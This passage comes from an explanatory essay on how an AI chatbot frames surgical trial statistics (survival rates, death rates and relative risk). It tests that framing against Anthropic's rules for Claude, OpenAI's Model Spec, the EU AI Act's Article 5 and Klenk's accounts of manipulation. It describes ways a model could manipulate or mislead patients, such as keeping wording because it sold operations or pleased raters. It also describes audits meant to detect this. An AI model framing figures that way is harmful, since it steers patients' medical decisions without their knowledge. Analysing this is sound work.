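An equivalent, truthful frame would breach this rule only if Claude used it to make someone believe something false. "90 survive" would be a breach if Claude chose those words to make the patient overestimate the survival rate. If he understands the figure correctly, he has no false impression of it, even if the wording changes how afraid he is. A breach doesn't require harm, and Anthropic rules out even white lies.

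A second rule covers some of the remaining cases. Anthropic defines manipulation as trying to influence people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, and tells Claude not to use "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Claude would seem to breach this rule if it chose the survival wording because people consent more readily after hearing it, but that depends on whether the patient's response is a bias. If McKenzie and colleagues are right, the patient may be sensibly treating the wording as a hint, and Claude would not be exploiting a weakness if the hint were honest.

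Anthropic allows compassionate framing. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks what they could have done differently, Claude can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time. With a patient facing a difficult diagnosis, Claude may need to find out gently whether he wants to hear the odds at all. Claude could therefore give the survival rate first to a patient who has asked to hear the figures that way. The rule gives less guidance about a patient who hasn't said what he wants, because both frames are accurate and only one is comforting.

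OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. It also says that its models should be objective by default and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The 2025 rules count selective emphasis as steering, so a truthful frame could breach them if it served an agenda, such as getting more people to have surgery, even if nobody was harmed. A model that quoted survival rates out of habit would have no such agenda.

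According to Techyes, OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to give the same factual answer however a user phrases the question. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 against a similar standard for advice and found that it fell short. Advice involves more than facts, but that distinction matters little to a patient who gets different advice because he typed "die".

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher threshold. *Article 5* of the Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that the conditions are cumulative, so a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

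- The AI system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot's statement that "90 of 100 survive" would rarely meet all four conditions. The patient can work out the number of deaths, so it is hard to argue that one true sentence appreciably impaired his ability to decide. If the operation is good for him, he also suffers no significant harm. The case would be stronger against a clinic whose chatbot systematically used survival rates to sell an operation more dangerous than the alternative. The clinic might not know which patients would otherwise have refused, but Article 5 also covers distorting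 the behaviour of a group. The clinic could measure that effect by randomly assigning patients to different wordings.

*Recital 29*, in the European Commission's guide to the Act, explains that a company can breach the prohibition without intending significant harm. The company may be excused if the distortion came from outside factors that it could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled. The prohibition also doesn't cover lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, or ordinary legitimate advertising. A surgeon's practice could fall under the medical exception, but it is less clear that a general chatbot's summary would.

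The European Commission has published guidelines setting out its interpretation of these prohibitions. The law firm Freshfields reports that the guidelines treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to influence behaviour or if it objectively aims to do so. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the prohibition. For deceptive techniques, which involve false or misleading information, the effect of deceiving people can be enough. A survival wording that nobody selected for its influence might therefore count as incidental, unless it misled patients. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, warns in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that some of the Act's prohibitions can apply regardless of intention, so a company can't safely rely on a lack of intent as a defence.

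Other laws may be more useful to a misled patient. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU data protection and online platform laws already restrict manipulative practices in their own areas. Consumer law also prohibits unfair commercial practices that cause financial harm, whether or not a company uses AI.

### A habit of wording with no settled purpose

Suppose a model writes "90 of 100 survive" because most of the hospital leaflets it learned from did. It may have no view about how frightened a patient should be, so Noggle's question of whether the speaker is moving him away from her own ideal has no answer. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers an account of manipulation that doesn't require such a view. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, a person acts manipulatively if two things are true:

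- He aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- He disregards whether that method reveals any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk calls this careless influence. It applies to the doctor who has learned that patients consent more often when they hear survival rates, and who has never considered how frightened a patient ought to be. She seemed blameless under Noggle's 1996 standard, but she isn't under Klenk's account, because she would have used the wording whether or not it helped the patient see his reasons.

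Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) explains that the label later changed from "careless" to "indifferent" because manipulators often plan with great care. Klenk also interprets the first condition in terms of function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, even if no individual intended that result. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives a similar example of software that tries different web designs on visitors and automatically keeps the most effective one. The site's owner may end up using a manipulative design without meaning to trick anyone.

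A trained habit can arise in a similar way, so the verdict depends on why training favoured the wording. The table applies Klenk's account to four hypothetical histories of the same sentence.

| Why the model writes "90 survive" | Is influencing the reader its function? | Did training favour it for revealing reasons? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies the usual wording of leaflets | No | No | No |
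| People rating its replies liked the reassuring tone | Yes, to please the reader | No | Yes, but not towards surgery |
| A clinic kept the wording that sold most operations | Yes, to sell surgery | No | Yes |
| Testers kept the wording that best helped patients weigh their options | Yes, to help them decide | Yes | No |

The first verdict is the least secure. The people who wrote the leaflets, whose wording the model inherited, may have chosen survival rates to win consent. If so, the model is in a similar position to James, the cafeteria expert who left another manager's arrangement in place, except that James knew what the arrangement did.

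Influence that bypasses a person's reasoning isn't always manipulative, so the first condition can't simply be dropped. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives an example in which another person's presence floods a man named Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive a past relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. A frame that a model merely copied could affect a patient in much the same way.

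Klenk recognises a risk that every generative AI system will count as manipulative, since a program that predicts the next word isn't obviously trying to reveal reasons to anyone. That would make the label useless. Asking why training favoured a particular habit avoids this result, though outsiders seldom know the answer. Klenk suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A tester could ask a model for an ordinary summary of a trial, then for the summary that would best help a patient decide. If only the second summary mentioned the deaths, that would be some evidence that the model doesn't normally choose its wording to inform, although it might also have left them out of the first to be brief.

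*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, avoids the problem of intention differently, by defining deception as conveying something unreliable, judged against the facts and documents that the auditors treat as true. If the trial found that 90 of 100 patients survived, the survival wording is accurate by this standard. Auditors could detect a misleading suggestion this way, but they couldn't tell from a single transcript why the model left out the deaths.

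Klenk's account is less helpful for deciding whether a wording is acceptable. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning, and Klenk counts this as manipulation. By the same reasoning, a clinic would be manipulating its patients if it gave them complete, balanced figures only because those figures sold more operations. That may be a fair criticism of the clinic, but its patients would have little to complain about.

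In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) treats being manipulated as a separate matter, arguing that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, Othello's beliefs would be just as manipulated if Iago were a robot. A chatbot without intentions could therefore leave a patient manipulated if it denied him information he was entitled to. Yeo's duty of disclosure entitles patients to such information from their doctors. Whether they are entitled to it from a chatbot is less settled, but a company that offers medical summaries invites people to rely on them in a similar way.

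### One default wording for many patients

A doctor might discuss this operation with 100 patients a year, and a popular chatbot might discuss it with a million. If the frame changes 5% of decisions, that is 5 decisions a year for the doctor and 50,000 for the chatbot. Each patient has the same grounds for complaint either way, but the chatbot's developer has much more reason to find out how its default wording affects decisions.

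A uniform default can lead fewer people to the wrong choice than varied wording does. If 70% of those 50,000 patients would consent on reflection, a survival default would lead 15,000 to a choice they would reject on reflection. If they instead saw many different doctors, half of whom used each wording, the number would be about 25,000. But everyone misled by the default would be a patient who should refuse by their own standards. A doctor giving a second opinion might frame the figures differently, whereas the same chatbot would usually repeat its frame if asked again.

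If the chatbot uses the same default wording for everyone, its choice of wording is also uninformative, as it is when the private clinic's seller always quotes survival rates. A trusting patient may still hear "survive" as encouragement, even though the chatbot has nothing to sell.

Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". This is a reason to give both the survival rate and the death rate. A doctor who knows her patient might have a good reason to stress survival, but a chatbot can't assume that the same emphasis will suit 1,000 strangers. Anthropic also warns that if Claude nudges people towards its own views, the effect on society could be much larger than if one person did so.

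Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* argues that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards than people ordinarily are. Tarsney proposes calling a statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. This standard doesn't require intent, so it is easier to apply to a chatbot. But the same sentence could then be manipulative for one reader and harmless for another, as the survival wording would be in the earlier model of how patients weigh the risk of death. A developer can't judge a default wording by this standard without knowing how many readers of each kind will see it.

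Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, describe how deception can become part of a chatbot's default settings and ordinary conversation. They suggest raising awareness, giving users tools and improving enforcement. Awareness is the least promising of these for framing, since people who know that two frames are equivalent can still respond to them differently. Klenk also objects to policies that leave victims to uncover manipulation. One developer can change a default more easily than a million patients can learn to convert every statistic they read.

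### Summarising a surgical trial

Suppose a patient asks an assistant to summarise a trial in which 10 of 100 people died with surgery and 16 of 100 died without it, over the same period. The assistant could write any of these:

- *Survival:* "With surgery, 90 of 100 survive instead of 84."
- *Mortality:* "With surgery, 10 of 100 die instead of 16."
- *Relative:* "With surgery, deaths fall by 37.5%."
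- *Mixed, with advice:* "In the trial, 10 of 100 people died with surgery and 90 survived. Without it, 16 died and 84 survived. I would lean towards surgery because of the 6 fewer deaths per 100, but a long recovery could be a reason to decide against it."

The first two are equivalent. The relative figure can be calculated from either of them, since (16 − 10) / 16 = 37.5%, but they can't be recovered from it, because many different trials could have produced the same percentage.

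| Deaths per 10,000 without surgery | Deaths per 10,000 with surgery | Relative fall | Deaths prevented per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1,000 | 37.5% | 600 |
| 160 | 100 | 37.5% | 60 |
| 16 | 10 | 37.5% | 6 |

The first row is the patient's trial. To recover its results from the percentage, he needs the base rate, the risk of dying without surgery. If the assistant adds that 16 of 100 die without surgery, he can calculate that 16 × (1 − 0.375) = 10 die with it, and the wording becomes equivalent to the others. The assistant could also truthfully say that surgery increases the number of survivors by 7%, since 6 / 84 is about 0.07. That describes the same benefit but sounds much less impressive.

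To judge the wordings, it helps to ask whether each implies something false, whether the patient would object if he saw the other frame, and whether he can question any recommendation the wording contains.

| Wording | Implies something false? | Would he object? | Can he question the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Probably not | Perhaps | Not easily, since it is only a hint |
| Mortality | Probably not | Perhaps | Not easily, since it is only a hint |
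| Relative, without the base rate | Quite possibly | Probably | Not easily, since it is only a hint |
| Mixed, with advice | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

**False suggestions.** A patient who hears that deaths fall by 37.5% may think that surgery saves 37 or 38 of every 100 patients, when it saves 6. The survival and mortality wordings are safer because they include the comparison with no surgery, so the patient can see that surgery improves the chances of survival. Gigerenzer's heart patient had to guess whether it would from the doctor's choice of words.

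All four wordings could still suggest too much certainty. If the trial had only 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 6 fewer deaths per 100 would run from about 3 more deaths with surgery to about 15 fewer. The difference could then be due to chance, and would be a weak reason to recommend surgery. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about 3 to 9 fewer deaths per 100. The assistant should therefore mention the size of the trial, whichever frame it uses.

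A patient who based his decision on the relative figure and then learned that surgery saves 6 in 100 could fairly complain that the assistant gave him no way to work that out. He has a weaker complaint about the survival or mortality wording, since he only had to subtract to get the other number. But if seeing that number changes his mind, he might still feel that the assistant should have given him both.

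The frame that favours surgery may also differ here from the one in the doctor's case. Under prospect theory's 1992 value function, going from 84 survivors to 90 adds about 3 points of value, while going from 16 deaths to 10 removes about 9 points of loss. The mortality wording should therefore make surgery more attractive, because surgery is now the option with fewer deaths. Under fuzzy-trace theory, the wording should make no difference, since some people live and some die with either option. If prospect theory is right, a developer who made a chatbot avoid death rates to spare patients' feelings could make those patients less willing to have an operation that might save their lives.

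The patient's objection is an imperfect guide. He might object only because the word "die" frightened him, or accept a summary that led him to a poor choice. Asking him whether the assistant left out anything he needed is more informative than asking whether he likes the other wording.

**Open advice.** The first three wordings don't state a recommendation, but a patient may infer one, especially from a fall of 37.5%. The assistant may not have formed that opinion. The mixed wording gives an opinion and a reason for it, so the patient can ask whether the result applies to someone his age, or how long the recovery takes.

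Openly stated advice can still be bad, because a model's recommendation can depend on the frame. A developer should check that the assistant favours surgery whether the trial's report gives only survival rates or only death rates.

Anthropic's rules would forbid the relative wording if Claude used it to exaggerate the benefit, but Article 5 probably wouldn't apply, because a patient who chooses an operation that lowers his risk of dying is unlikely to suffer significant harm from the choice. A summary can therefore do badly on all three questions and still be legal.

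Some patients want the results without an opinion. For them, the assistant can leave out the last sentence of the mixed wording and give a recommendation if they ask.
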